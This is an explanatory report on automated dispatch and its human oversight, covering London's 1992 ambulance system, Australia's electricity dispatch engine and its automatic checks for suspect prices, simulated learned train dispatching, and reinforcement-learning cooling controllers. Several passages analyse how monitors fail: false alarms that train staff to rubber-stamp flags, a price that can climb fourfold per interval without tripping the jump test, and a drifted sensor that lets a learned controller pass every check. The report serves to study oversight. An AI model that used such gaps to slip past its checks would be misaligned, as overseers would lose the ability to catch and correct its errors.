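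Average ringing times peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October. The share of ambulances arriving within 15 minutes fell well below the month's average, and some took several hours, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

The claim that the delays killed as many as 20 patients is unproven. Another report in The Independent that week put the toll at between 10 and 20, a union document blamed the computer directly for patients' deaths, and McGrath's thesis presents 20 deaths as fact. But only a coroner's court could determine whether a delay had caused a death, and the inquiry team was told that none of the 26 cases coroners had considered since November 1991 had ended with a finding that the service was to blame. That doesn't prove the delays harmed nobody, since a court may be unable to tell whether a patient would have survived with a faster ambulance.

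### The crash of 4 November

During the failure on 26 and 27 October, the computers kept running and the program did what its designers had intended. Shortly after 2am on 4 November, however, the system slowed and then locked up, and restarting the workstations didn't help.

The inquiry team traced the crash to a mistake a programmer had made about three weeks earlier. Each time the system mobilised a vehicle, the faulty code used a little of the server's memory and never released it, so the server eventually ran out. The team thought ordinary testing would probably have missed the mistake.

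A second server should have taken over. The supplier, Systems Options, had set up that switchover only for the paperless version, because the printers were supposed to be temporary. When the service returned to printed forms on 27 October, it made dispatching safer but lost its automatic backup. Nobody had tested a server failure with the printers in use, and there was no record of such a test for the paperless version either.

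Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure none had gone missing, then went back to paper forms, telephones and radio, the remaining fallback. Few calls come in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

### What the inquiry blamed

The design was heavily criticised because it needed near-perfect information about vehicles in a city where radio signals often failed. In a later case study, the Royal Academy of Engineering also raised concern about a limited understanding of how the whole system would behave.

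The inquiry team also criticised the procurement. The winning consortium bid £937,463, about £700,000 less than the next lowest bid. Systems Options, a small firm that had never built a comparable system, quoted just £35,000 for developing the dispatch software. The purchasing rules favoured the lowest price, and nobody seems to have asked why this bid was so low. The timetable allowed about six months for work that, according to the project group's minutes, would normally take eighteen.

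Many staff had trained so long before the launch that they had forgotten some of what they had learned, and ambulance crews and control-room staff had trained separately. On the morning of the launch, control-room staff were sitting in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues with whom they used to solve problems. The system still had 81 known faults, two of them in a category that the service defined as severe.

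Managers had repeatedly blamed crews for misusing the equipment. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this and considered misuse one of many contributing factors. The control-room staff McGrath interviewed described crews sticking screwdrivers into aerials, but these staff had been in open conflict with the crews. Even if crews had cooperated perfectly, the radio black spots would have kept producing wrong data.

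### A slower replacement

The inquiry team still wanted computer dispatching, but in stages. Software would first help staff take calls, then give human allocators reliable vehicle information, and later suggest which ambulances to send. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only when everyone had full confidence in the suggestions.

In the meantime the service relied on paper, which was also dangerous. In June 1994 an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. Work on a new call-taking system began in April 1995, and the service introduced it in January and February 1996.

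Greenwood, Khajeh-Hosseini and Sommerville (2010), in *Lessons from the Failure and Subsequent Success of a Complex Healthcare Sector IT Project*, compare the 1992 system with its successor. The service built the later system in-house, without a tight deadline, to support staff decisions. It started very simply and grew in small steps, and staff could veto changes. By September 1996, the share of calls dispatched within three minutes had risen from 38% to 60%. The software does not account for all of the improvement, because the service had also changed its shift rosters and received £14.8 million of extra investment, according to Hansard (1994).

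Later replacements had trouble too. When the service switched to the CommandPoint system in June 2011, staff had to return to paper until engineers restored the old software. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the second attempt, in March 2012, followed three live tests with real emergency calls.

### Which failures depended on fixed rules

The program treated its records as correct partly because of how its designers wrote the rules. Suppose the nearest ambulance is apparently five minutes away, but there is a 30% chance that its record is wrong, which would add ten minutes. Its expected arrival time is $5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 8$ minutes. An ambulance seven minutes away with a 2% chance of the same error has an expected time of 7.2 minutes, so it is the better choice. A learned model could estimate these probabilities from past data, but conventional software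 could also use them if somebody supplied the numbers.

Fixed rules also had an advantage, because engineers could trace the missing 53rd vehicle to a formula and correct it. If a learned dispatcher neglected certain ambulances, its engineers might notice the pattern but find nothing so simple to fix. A learned dispatcher might also do badly on a day like 26 October, when the data looked nothing like a normal day's.

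The feedback loop would threaten any dispatcher whose mistakes create more work for the people correcting it. Requests for human help also piled up for Waymo's driverless taxis during a blackout. An AI agent might sort the exception messages by urgency, or even contact the crews itself, which could break the loop at the point where the allocators used to. But if it judged urgency from the same wrong statuses, the patients who most needed attention could go unnoticed.

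Neither the untested backup nor the choice to remove the paper and launch across London in one morning had anything to do with the kind of software. An AI agent sending its orders through the same server would also have stopped working on 4 November.

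## Australia's five-minute electricity dispatch and its review of suspect results

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs eastern Australia's National Electricity Market, which has five regions: Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. Every five minutes, AEMO's dispatch engine sends generators new instructions. Nobody approves them first, whereas a call taker had to accept the proposals of London's 1992 software. Staff review a result only if an automatic test flags it, and by then the generators are already acting on it.

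The engine dispatches autonomously, though it uses mathematical optimisation rather than a learned system. AEMO publishes unusually detailed records of what happened when people checked its results.

### From offers to instructions

Generators offer power in price bands, with some megawatts at one price and more at a higher one, and they can move power between bands at short notice, which is called rebidding. AEMO adds a demand forecast, the capability of the transmission lines, the present state of the grid, and a forecast of what each wind and solar farm could produce. The Dispute Resolution Panel's *Application for compensation in relation to the scheduling error* (2023), a ruling on a fault in the engine, describes the calculation as linear programming. In simplified form, it is economic dispatch with offer prices in place of fuel costs, and with the grid's limits added:

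$$\min \sum_i p_i x_i + \sum_k M_k v_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = D, \quad \sum_i a_{k,i}\, x_i \le b_k + v_k, \quad v_k \ge 0$$

where $x_i$ is the output taken from offer *i* at price $p_i$, and $D$ is demand. Each $b_k$ is a limit, such as the capacity of a line. The engine may exceed limit *k* by an amount $v_k$, but only at a very high penalty $M_k$, so normally every $v_k$ is zero.

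Suppose plant A offers 300 MW at A$40 per megawatt-hour, plant B offers 300 MW at A$90, and demand is 500 MW. The engine takes all 300 MW from A and 200 MW from B. Both plants receive A$90 per megawatt-hour, because the next megawatt would come from B.

The same calculation also schedules reserves, which keep the grid's frequency stable when a large plant or line fails. In the example, B has 100 MW of capacity left over, which is enough if the grid needs 100 MW of reserve. But if a software fault raises that requirement to 150 MW, no combination of A and B can meet it, so the engine has to break a limit and incur the penalty.

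The penalty then feeds into the price. In one interval on 27 January 2021, it produced an original price in Tasmania of more than A$1.8 million per megawatt-hour, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022). AEMO's systems reduce such prices to the legal maximum before publishing them.

Coal, gas and hydro plants must follow the megawatt target they receive. A wind or solar farm can usually produce whatever the weather allows, except in intervals when the dispatch engine caps its output.

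### The test for a suspicious price

After bad data distorted prices four times in 2004, AEMO's predecessor, NEMMCO, asked for a way to correct them. In one case, a false reading on a line pushed Victoria's price to A$9,501 for five minutes. NEMMCO's *Proposed Code Change to Introduce Revision of Dispatch Pricing* (2005) divides the work between software and people. Automatic checks could find unusual results but could not reliably tell which were wrong. NEMMCO thought control-room staff could normally do so quickly and reliably.

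In each region, software compares the new price $P_i$ with the previous one, $P_{i-1}$, using two parameters. $X$ is an amount in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour and $Y$ is a multiple. If both prices are larger than $X$, ignoring minus signs, the change is suspicious when

$$\frac{|P_i - P_{i-1}|}{\min(|P_i|, |P_{i-1}|)} > Y$$

If either price is no larger than $X$, the ratio could become enormous for trivial changes, so the test becomes

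$$|P_i - P_{i-1}| > X \times Y$$

AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) sets $X$ at 20 in all five regions, and $Y$ at 4 in Tasmania and 3 elsewhere. AEMO proposed a new $X$ for every region in June 2026 and published its decision in September (AEMO, *Amendment of trigger thresholds in automated procedures consultation*, 2026), so $X$ may no longer be 20.

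The software flags a result for review if the price is suspicious and the planned flow on an interconnector, a line joining two regions, has changed by more than a set number of megawatts. It ignores the flow condition only when a region is cut off from the others.

Queensland met both conditions at 16:35 on 24 January 2021, and the software flagged the interval. The price rose by A$1,746.10, from A$426.96 to A$2,173.06. This increase was 4.1 times the smaller price, above the limit of 3. The flow on the main interconnector with New South Wales changed by 454 MW, above the threshold of 240 MW.

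The thresholds in AEMO's 2023 document would not flag South Australia's 17:20 interval on 2 January 2021. The price rose from minus A$100.54 to A$31.97. That change of A$132.51 is 4.1 times the smaller price in absolute terms, so the price counts as suspicious. But flow on the Heywood interconnector with Victoria changed by 177 MW, which is below the 300 MW threshold. The threshold at the time was 150 MW, and the software flagged the interval. The price had risen because generators rebid at higher prices, so the newer threshold gives the better result here.

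The test detects sudden jumps, so it can miss an error that grows over several intervals. With $Y = 3$, a price can quadruple from one interval to the next without being flagged, whatever happens to the flows. It could therefore rise from A$50 to A$200, A$800, A$3,200 and A$12,800 in 20 minutes without the software marking any of these steps as suspect.

### Thirty minutes to object

When the software flags an interval, it automatically notifies the market that the prices are not firm. Later intervals also come under review until staff decide on the flagged interval or 30 minutes have passed since it began. Staff may reject the prices only if they find a *manifestly incorrect input*, such as a physically impossible meter reading. Prices from the most recent interval not under review then replace the rejected ones. If staff accept the prices, or do nothing for 30 minutes, the original prices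 stand.

This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which the software's result stands unless staff reject it within 30 minutes. NEMMCO chose that limit because an error that staff could not find in 30 minutes would probably need detailed analysis lasting until at least the end of the next working day, and traders would not know what they had paid until then. The trade-off is reasonable for prices, but it means that a suspect result also stands when the control room is too busy to check it.

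The review sometimes works as NEMMCO intended, as it did on 9 March 2017, when many grid measurements were wrong at once. According to AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report MII Event 09 March 2017* (2017), the software flagged the interval ending at 10:15, staff found the bad data, and the 10:10 prices replaced the wrong ones.

### How often the flags were right

In 2020 the software flagged 376 intervals. Staff accepted the prices in all of them, and a later investigation found no incorrect inputs. AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021) acknowledges that a procedure that produces only false alarms could not be considered effective in absolute terms.

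In 2021 the software flagged 616 intervals, five of which were wrong. Staff rejected the prices in two of these, on 17 June, and accepted the other three. One of the three was the Queensland interval from the worked example. AEMO had lost measurements from the grid, and the test flagged the resulting price, but staff accepted it. They accepted another wrong price ten minutes later. The third was a Tasmanian price on 27 January, which was wrong because somebody had inadvertently disabled a protection scheme on the undersea cable to Victoria.

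| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals flagged | 376 | 616 |
| Truly wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong and rejected by staff | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong but accepted by staff | 0 | 3 |

The rubber-stamp test used in the German and US cases also applies here. In 2021, staff accepted all 611 good results and three of the five bad ones (60%), so their approval carried only a little information. Five bad intervals are very little data, and they came from only three days. Counted by day, staff caught the problem once and missed it twice.

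By late January 2021, every flag for more than a year had been false, so staff had good reason to expect another false alarm. This expectation may have contributed to the mistakes, though bad data can also be hard to find in half an hour. Either way, NEMMCO seems to have been too confident that staff could normally recognise a wrong result.

These counts also leave out bad inputs that never triggered a flag. For example, two incorrect inputs in 2022 affected reserve prices, which the test did not cover at the time.

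### Why AEMO's predecessor dropped the accuracy target

NEMMCO originally expected fewer than eight false flags a year, and the rules required a majority of flagged intervals to be justified. An interval counted as justified if it had an incorrect input or came immediately after one that did, because the return to normal also makes the price jump.

In November 2008, NEMMCO asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, to remove this requirement. It argued that the standard was unachievable and that removing it would not affect how the market worked. Industry representatives agreed, provided that the annual reviews continued. Nobody objected, and the change took effect on 27 February 2009, according to AEMC's *Removal of Performance Standard for Identifying Manifestly Incorrect Inputs* (2009). The change also ended NEMMCO's duty to review the test whenever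 an annual report showed that the standard had not been met.

The arithmetic supports NEMMCO. In 2005 it estimated that bad data significantly distorted prices less than once in 17,000 intervals, or about six times a year. If the interval after each error also counts, about twelve flags a year are justified, so the standard allows at most twelve false ones. A year has about 105,000 intervals, so to meet the standard the software could wrongly flag only about one normal interval in 9,000. In 2021 it wrongly flagged one in 172. More than 99% of its flags were false, even though it correctly left 99.4% of normal intervals alone.

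Any monitor that looks for rare errors has this problem, including one that watches a learned dispatcher. Even if it is right about 99.4% of normal decisions, it wrongly flags the other 0.6%, and those false alarms can outnumber the real errors it catches.

Higher thresholds would have reduced the false flags but let more real errors through. However, without the standard, AEMO could report a year of nothing but false alarms without breaking any rule. AEMO traced 46% of the false flags in 2020 to the Heywood interconnector, mostly because wind and solar farms had rebid, and another 34% to the Terranora interconnector between Queensland and New South Wales. Most of the Terranora flags arose because wasting electricity appears to save money when prices are negative, so the dispatch engine shifted the flow back and forth to increase losses in the line. The annual reviews eventually led AEMO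 to raise both thresholds in July 2022, about 18 months after the end of 2020, the year that had exposed the problem.

AEMO then extended the test to reserves to catch errors like those of 2022. From December 2023, the software flagged any interval in which a region required more than 500 MW of one type of reserve. That requirement depends on the largest single failure the grid must be able to survive. When maintenance took lines out of service in northern New South Wales in March and April 2026, the largest such failure was the loss of an interconnector that could be carrying more than 800 MW. The high reserve requirements were correct, but the software flagged them for long periods.

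AEMO had sent 6,650 automatic notices that year by 7 April, according to its *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026). Each flagged interval produces one notice when the review opens and another when it closes, so the number of flagged intervals was probably closer to half that. AEMO raised the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April, after market participants complained and with more line outages due. The fixed threshold had been a useful sign of error only while the grid was in its usual state.

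### Prices can go back, but electricity cannot

If staff reject a price 25 minutes after its interval began, AEMO can still replace it before settlement. But generators have already followed the original instruction for five minutes, and four more rounds of instructions after it. If the bad input was still present, those rounds were wrong too. NEMMCO recognised this problem in 2005 and asked for compensation for generators that had increased their output in response to a price that was later withdrawn.

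On 19 August 2025, a company that forecasts output for wind and solar farms sent AEMO forecasts of zero megawatts for many of them. The fault affected 34 plants from 11:45 to 12:15, according to *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025) on WattClarity, a website that follows the market. The engine set the plants' expected output to zero and planned the rest of the system without them. But it had not capped their output, and wind and sunlight were still available, so many continued to generate almost as before.

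At one point, the plants' output was about 1,700 MW above the engine's targets. When generation exceeds demand, a grid's frequency rises. According to AEMO's account, quoted by WattClarity, the frequency was outside its normal band from 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, against a standard of 50. Replacing the prices would not have lowered the frequency. The supplier found its mistake and withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's systems automatically switched back to their own forecasts.

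This was a common-cause failure, because one faulty supplier affected dozens of plants at once. The fallback worked because AEMO's own forecasts did not depend on that supplier. A more accurate model from the same company might have improved forecasts on normal days, but it would not have removed the need for a second source.

### The software fault of 10 August 2022

The review of suspect prices covers bad inputs, but on 10 August 2022 a programming error made the dispatch engine produce wrong results from correct inputs. The error was in an upgrade that AEMO had installed, which took effect at 11:30. It made the reserve requirements far too high in every region and distorted a requirement for stabilising services in Queensland.

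This was the impossible reserve problem from the example with plants A and B, but across the whole market. In all 13 intervals from 11:35 to 12:35, the engine could not satisfy every limit. Under the rules, the software then automatically relaxes the limits it could not meet and reruns the calculation, which removes the penalties from the price. If that fails, the software makes another automatic run, and after that staff do it by hand.

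The automatic repair counted as successful in seven of the 13 intervals. But it used the same faulty software, so its prices could still be absurd. The figures below, in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, come from the panel's ruling:

| Interval and region | Faulty engine | After automatic repair | Previous engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:35, Tasmania | 15,500.00 | 13,248.39 | 233.35 |
| 11:40, Tasmania | 15,500.00 | 15,500.00 | 487.36 |
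| 11:50, South Australia | 5,140.45 | 5,140.45 | 468.11 |

Staff noticed the abnormal results and reinstalled the previous version, which ran from the interval ending at 12:40. They had to stop the whole faulty system because correcting individual prices would have left the next round just as wrong. This override took about an hour, or 13 rounds of instructions.

The next day, AEMO recalculated all 13 sets of prices with the old version and the original inputs. The rules on incorrect inputs did not apply because the inputs had been correct, and no rule provided for replacing prices that the automatic repair had supposedly fixed. The Dispute Resolution Panel, which decides compensation claims under the market's rules and is separate from the regulator, nevertheless accepted AEMO's approach as reasonable in the circumstances.

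None of this changed the instructions that generators had already followed. The panel points out that even the normal repair runs recalculate only prices, not megawatt targets. Generators whose targets had been too low could therefore claim lost income. For each interval, AEMO compared a plant's actual target with the one the old engine would have given it.

Suppose a plant received a target of 100 MW when it should have received 160 MW. Over five minutes, it lost the chance to sell $60 \times 5/60 = 5$ megawatt-hours. At a price of A$300 per megawatt-hour and a running cost of A$50 per megawatt-hour, the loss is A$1,250, ignoring small adjustments for network losses and metering.

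The panel awarded ten companies A$228,286.84 in total. Nearly half went to the Hydro-Electric Corporation, whose plants are in Tasmania. A Queensland generator withdrew its claim after the panel questioned it. The corrected Queensland price was negative in eight of the 13 intervals, so the generator had apparently gained overall from producing less.

The error was also fairly lucky, because asking for too much reserve wastes money and produces prices that are hard to overlook. If the same mistake had set the requirements too low, prices would probably have looked normal or slightly low, and staff might have taken much longer to notice. If a large plant had failed during that time, the grid could have been short of reserve, and compensation afterwards would not have prevented a blackout.

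AEMO could work out what should have happened because it had the old program and the exact inputs. An operator could do the same with a learned dispatcher if it kept every earlier model and a full record of the data. A replay would be less reliable with AI agents in grid control rooms, because they would also exchange messages with people, and nobody knows how those people would have answered different messages.

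### Directions to power stations, and the suspension of June 2022

AEMO can also intervene in the physical supply of electricity. The market's rules require it to manage the power system's daily operation and use reasonable endeavours to keep the system secure (AEMC 2019). Staff can direct a power station to start, stay on or change its output, even if the engine would have chosen otherwise. In an emergency, they can also order network companies to disconnect customers. Unlike a price correction, a direction can prevent harm, but only if it leaves the power station enough time to respond, and some take hours to start.

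Directions suit only a few plants at a time because, for each one, staff have to find a plant that can run, contact its operator, and account for its output in the rest of the dispatch. In June 2022, AEMO needed too many directions for this process to be practical.

Several coal units were out of service, the weather was cold, and coal and gas were very expensive. To limit long periods of extreme prices, the market applies a much lower price cap once the total of recent prices in a region passes a threshold. In June this cap was below some generators' running costs, and they withdrew capacity from the market. If AEMO directed a plant to run, its owner could claim compensation, so waiting for a direction could be more profitable than making an offer.

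The engine could choose only among the offers it had. It had no fault that day comparable to the one in August, and a better optimiser would have had the same shortage of offers. AEMO's staff filled the gaps by directing one plant after another, until there were too many directions to manage. On 15 June, AEMO suspended the spot market in all five regions for the first time.

AEMO continued to dispatch generators during the suspension but set prices under separate rules. Staff could plan the use of available plants together instead of relying on last-minute directions to keep the system running. AEMO lifted the suspension on 24 June. The safeguard that had contributed to the withdrawals remained, although the AEMC's *Calculating the cumulative price* (2026) has since revised how AEMO adds up prices once a region has passed the threshold.

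The London Ambulance Service's staff had also struggled to correct their system one case at a time, and recovered only after managers stopped automatic allocation. Unlike the ambulance service on the first day, AEMO already had rules for running the market during a suspension, so its staff did not have to invent a fallback during the shortage.

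## Learned controllers that act: simulated train dispatching and data-centre cooling

Australia's dispatch engine follows a formula that engineers wrote, so AEMO could rerun an earlier version and work out the right answer. A learned controller's rules emerge from training, and engineers have to test it to find out what it will do. Learned train dispatching has mostly stayed in simulators, but learned controllers have run real cooling plants since 2018. Cooling control is also a form of dispatching, because the controller decides every few minutes which chillers and pumps run and how hard.

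The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from the results of its actions. The *state* is the information it has, such as temperatures or train positions. An *action* is something it can do, such as starting a pump or holding a train. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Training looks for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the highest total reward over time:

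$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a cooling plant, the reward can be the negative of the energy used.

### How trains block each other without colliding

Trains are in *deadlock* when each waits for track that another waiting train occupies. For example, a single track might join two stations, A and B, with two platform tracks each. Two eastbound trains stand at A and one westbound train stands at B. An eastbound train can still use the free track at B. If the dispatcher gives that track to a second westbound train instead, all four platform tracks are full. The eastbound trains then need space at B and the westbound trains need space at A, so no train can move.

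The interlocking permits every step that leads to the deadlock. The last track at B was empty and no other train had a route to it, so the signal could clear. The signals then stay at stop, and no trains collide. Staff on a real railway can back a train out unless other trains have closed up behind it. In Flatland, an open-source railway simulator that researchers use to test dispatching methods, trains can only move forward, so a deadlock is permanent.

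*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats deadlock as a safety matter. Its Flatland reward penalises deadlock, but it also states a formal rule that no train may ever be deadlocked, and it can require one train to yield to another. A check that enforced this rule on every action would prevent deadlocks as interlocking prevents collisions. The paper's single-track test is deterministic once the scenario is fixed, so a check on a real line would also have to allow for breakdowns.

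### Separating departures from routes

In Flatland, every train picks one of five actions at each step: carry on as before, stop, go forward, turn left or turn right. Trains use the forward action both to enter the network and to move through it. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, found that fewer than 15% of a trained policy's forward actions were departures. The policy therefore gets little training in when to depart, although one badly timed departure can jam the network. Departure and movement decisions also conflict, because waiting may help the network while looking like a loss for the train that waits.

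They address this by training two policies. The departure policy can only release a train or make it wait. Its inputs include how full the map is, how much time remains, and where the train's two shortest paths overlap with those of trains already running. Once the train is on the track, the routing policy chooses at each switch between the planned path, an alternative path and stopping. Every train has its own copy of both policies.

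A separate program, the decision controller, restricts what the policies can do. It skips the departure decision before the train's scheduled departure time, or if no path would get the train to its destination before the simulation ends. Once the train is on the track, the controller removes moves that are infeasible at the train's current position. With this technique, called action masking, the policy doesn't have to learn that a train can't turn left where there is no track to the left. But a feasible move may still lead to deadlock several steps later, and the policies have to learn to avoid such moves themselves.

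Castagna and colleagues trained both policies to imitate a search program that tried out possible continuations in the simulator. They discarded the data from trains that failed to arrive, so the policies had successful trips to copy but probably few examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

### What happened as traffic grew

The study compared the system with four others. In the greedy method, each train takes the action that brings it closest to its target. Prioritised planning, which came from the winning entry in the 2020 Flatland competition, plans trains one at a time and fits each around those already planned. The other two were TreeLSTM, an earlier learned method, and a deadlock-avoidance heuristic with fixed paths. Each method ran 50 times at each of five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains.

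With 7 or 10 trains, everything except the greedy method performed about equally well. Prioritised planning got the most trains to their destinations, while the new departure policy was needlessly cautious. The learned system outperformed the others as traffic grew. With 80 trains, about half arrived and on average no more than four deadlocked. Castagna and colleagues report that, overall, nearly twice as many trains arrived as with the simple heuristics and single-policy learning.

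That leaves about 36 trains that neither arrived nor deadlocked, and most of them apparently never departed. The departure policy has no "cancel" action, and it kept holding trains until too little time remained. A real railway that ran only half its trains would be in serious trouble, even without deadlock. A rule against deadlock would not prevent this error of omission.

The test was deliberately extreme, with about 64 of the 80 trains active at once on a grid of 35 by 30 squares. All trains ran at the same speed, whereas prioritised planning and TreeLSTM were originally designed for mixed speeds, which lower the peak to about 46 active trains. Both methods did worse here than in their own publications. The results are good evidence that the new system handles this kind of congestion better, but weaker evidence that it is a better dispatcher in general.

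The denser tests also did not have more breakdowns. The malfunction probability falls from 1 in 540 with seven trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If this is the chance per train per step, some train breaks down about every 77 steps in the easiest test and every 90 in the hardest. So we can learn little from the study about a day when many trains fail.

Castagna and colleagues also replaced each policy in turn with a greedy one. With learned routing and greedy departures, the system matched the full version for up to ten trains. In denser traffic, it deadlocked about as often as the fully greedy method. Learned routing apparently can't make up for having too many trains on the track.

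### Trains that negotiate

*Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) also lets trains make their own decisions, but without a learned policy. Every five minutes, each train's software identifies the other trains that its train might meet in the next 15 minutes. It then uses conventional optimisation to draw up a plan for its own train and these neighbours. Neighbouring trains exchange plans and switch between them until their choices are compatible.

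The control centre then merges the plans and repairs any remaining clashes, though repairs were needed in only 3.5% of cases. Castagna and colleagues' system has no such central check before the trains move.

Naldini and colleagues simulated a 60 km line in Lombardy using OpenTrack, a detailed railway simulator. They compressed a day's timetable into seven hours, because the real timetable left little room for improvement, and delayed trains at random as they entered the area. Across 35 scenarios of 93 trains each, self-organisation reduced total delay by an average of 28% compared with first come, first served. The reduction was 4% compared with a central optimiser given three minutes to compute, and 2% when the optimiser first narrowed down each train's possible routes.

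A central optimiser given an hour did slightly better than the self-organising trains, but a dispatcher can't wait that long. The self-organising trains' advantage seems to come from splitting the problem up. Each train had about ten neighbours on average, whereas the central optimiser had to handle up to about 40 trains together.

These results show that dispatching can be distributed among trains without machine learning, but they can't be compared directly with the Flatland results, which count arrivals rather than minutes of delay. Naldini and colleagues argue that railways are reluctant to use learned methods because the methods are opaque and don't guarantee a feasible plan. DB InfraGO had similar reasons for not making ADA-PMB a purely learned system.

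### From the simulator to a railway

Flatland leaves out much of what makes dispatching difficult. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that its trains either cruise or stop, with no gradual acceleration. A real freight train may need more than a kilometre to stop. Castagna and colleagues also assume no shortage of crews or rolling stock and no communication failures, and they exclude safety issues.

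Better simulation can include braking and mixed train speeds, but wrong information is a harder problem. The London Ambulance Service's software failed largely because its vehicle records were wrong, while a Flatland policy receives the true position of every train near it. The OpenTrack study models the track and signalling much more closely, but trains entering late are its only source of disruption. Neither study tests a dispatcher whose data wrongly show an occupied platform as empty.

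### Google's step from advice to control

Google (2016) announced that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At that stage the software only made recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the 40% figure had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it.

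*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why Google moved from recommendations to direct control. Data-centre operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but implementing them took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. German train dispatchers made a similar complaint about ADA-PMB. DB InfraGO plans to make approval easier, whereas Google removed the approval step.

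Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software selects one combination and sends it from the cloud to the data centre. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described this as effectively handing over control, while Gamble and Gao emphasised that operators still supervised the system. Both descriptions fit a human on the loop, who supervises the system while it acts on its own.

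The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the low-confidence ones. It then checks the best remaining action against operator-defined safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks the instruction it receives against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud software alone cannot push the equipment past those limits. The cloud software and the local system stay in constant communication.

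Monitoring continues after the action takes effect. If the system violates a safety limit, control moves automatically to a neutral state, and a gradual transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment. Conventional rules can then run the plant. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and their commands override the software's.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. The improvement over the plant's historical performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Changes in weather or equipment may account for some of this improvement, because the comparison is with past performance.

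### Learned controllers since 2018

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public record does not rule out a more conventional controller that relies on predictions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the best technical account of a similar algorithm, which DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested on a university campus and in a building with shops and apartments.

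The state consisted of 50 measurements, and each action set 12 values, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions within the hard limits. Ten neural networks predicted the consequences, and the controller discarded an action unless

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a restricted quantity, such as water temperature, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions, and $u$ is the limit. The more the networks disagreed, the further the prediction had to be from the limit. The controller then usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it deliberately tried a promising action about which it was less certain, to learn from the result. That is about 14 small experiments a day on an occupied building.

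The learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran the plants on alternate days for three months, a much fairer comparison than Google's. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. If it exceeded a limit by too much or found no acceptable action, the conventional controller took over automatically. A person then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

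Later reports describe learned controllers in working facilities. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving 14% to 21% of cooling energy in a production data centre over 2,000 hours of experiments, without violating safety limits. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) put several learned controllers in direct control of removing acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions.

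Yokogawa's early figures include a 10% to 15% reduction in steam use and far less manual intervention by operators. Operators may have intervened less because they had less to correct or because they were paying less attention.

Phaidra, a Seattle company, sells a learned controller for the liquid cooling of AI data centres (Phaidra, 2026). Thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds, but conventional controllers react three to five minutes later, once the coolant has warmed. Phaidra's controller responds to the rise in electrical power in under ten seconds. In tests on working AI clusters, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending it to all its liquid-cooled sites.

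Most of these numbers come from the people who built the systems. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another operator would save.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, describes a more cautious way to introduce such a controller. Developers build safety limits in simulation, test the controller with real hardware, run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions are only logged, and then deploy it gradually. Shadow mode is good at exposing strange decisions, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

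### A wrong sensor value that looks normal

Luo and colleagues describe a site where the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) according to a master sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor showed 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit.

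That is a real saving if the master sensor is right. Suppose the chiller's sensor is right and the master sensor has drifted to read 2°F too low. The controller considers a setting of 46.5°F. The ten networks predict a master reading of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.2°F. These add up to 44.7°F, so the action passes. The spread is small because all ten networks learned from the same faulty sensor.

The setting is also within the 40°F to 52°F range that Luo and colleagues list for a chiller. If the local system checks the same range, the setting passes that check too. Monitoring then shows 44.5°F and no violation, although the water is actually at 46.5°F, so an operator relying on the screen has no reason to leave AI mode. The conventional controller would have chosen 45°F and stayed within the limit by luck.

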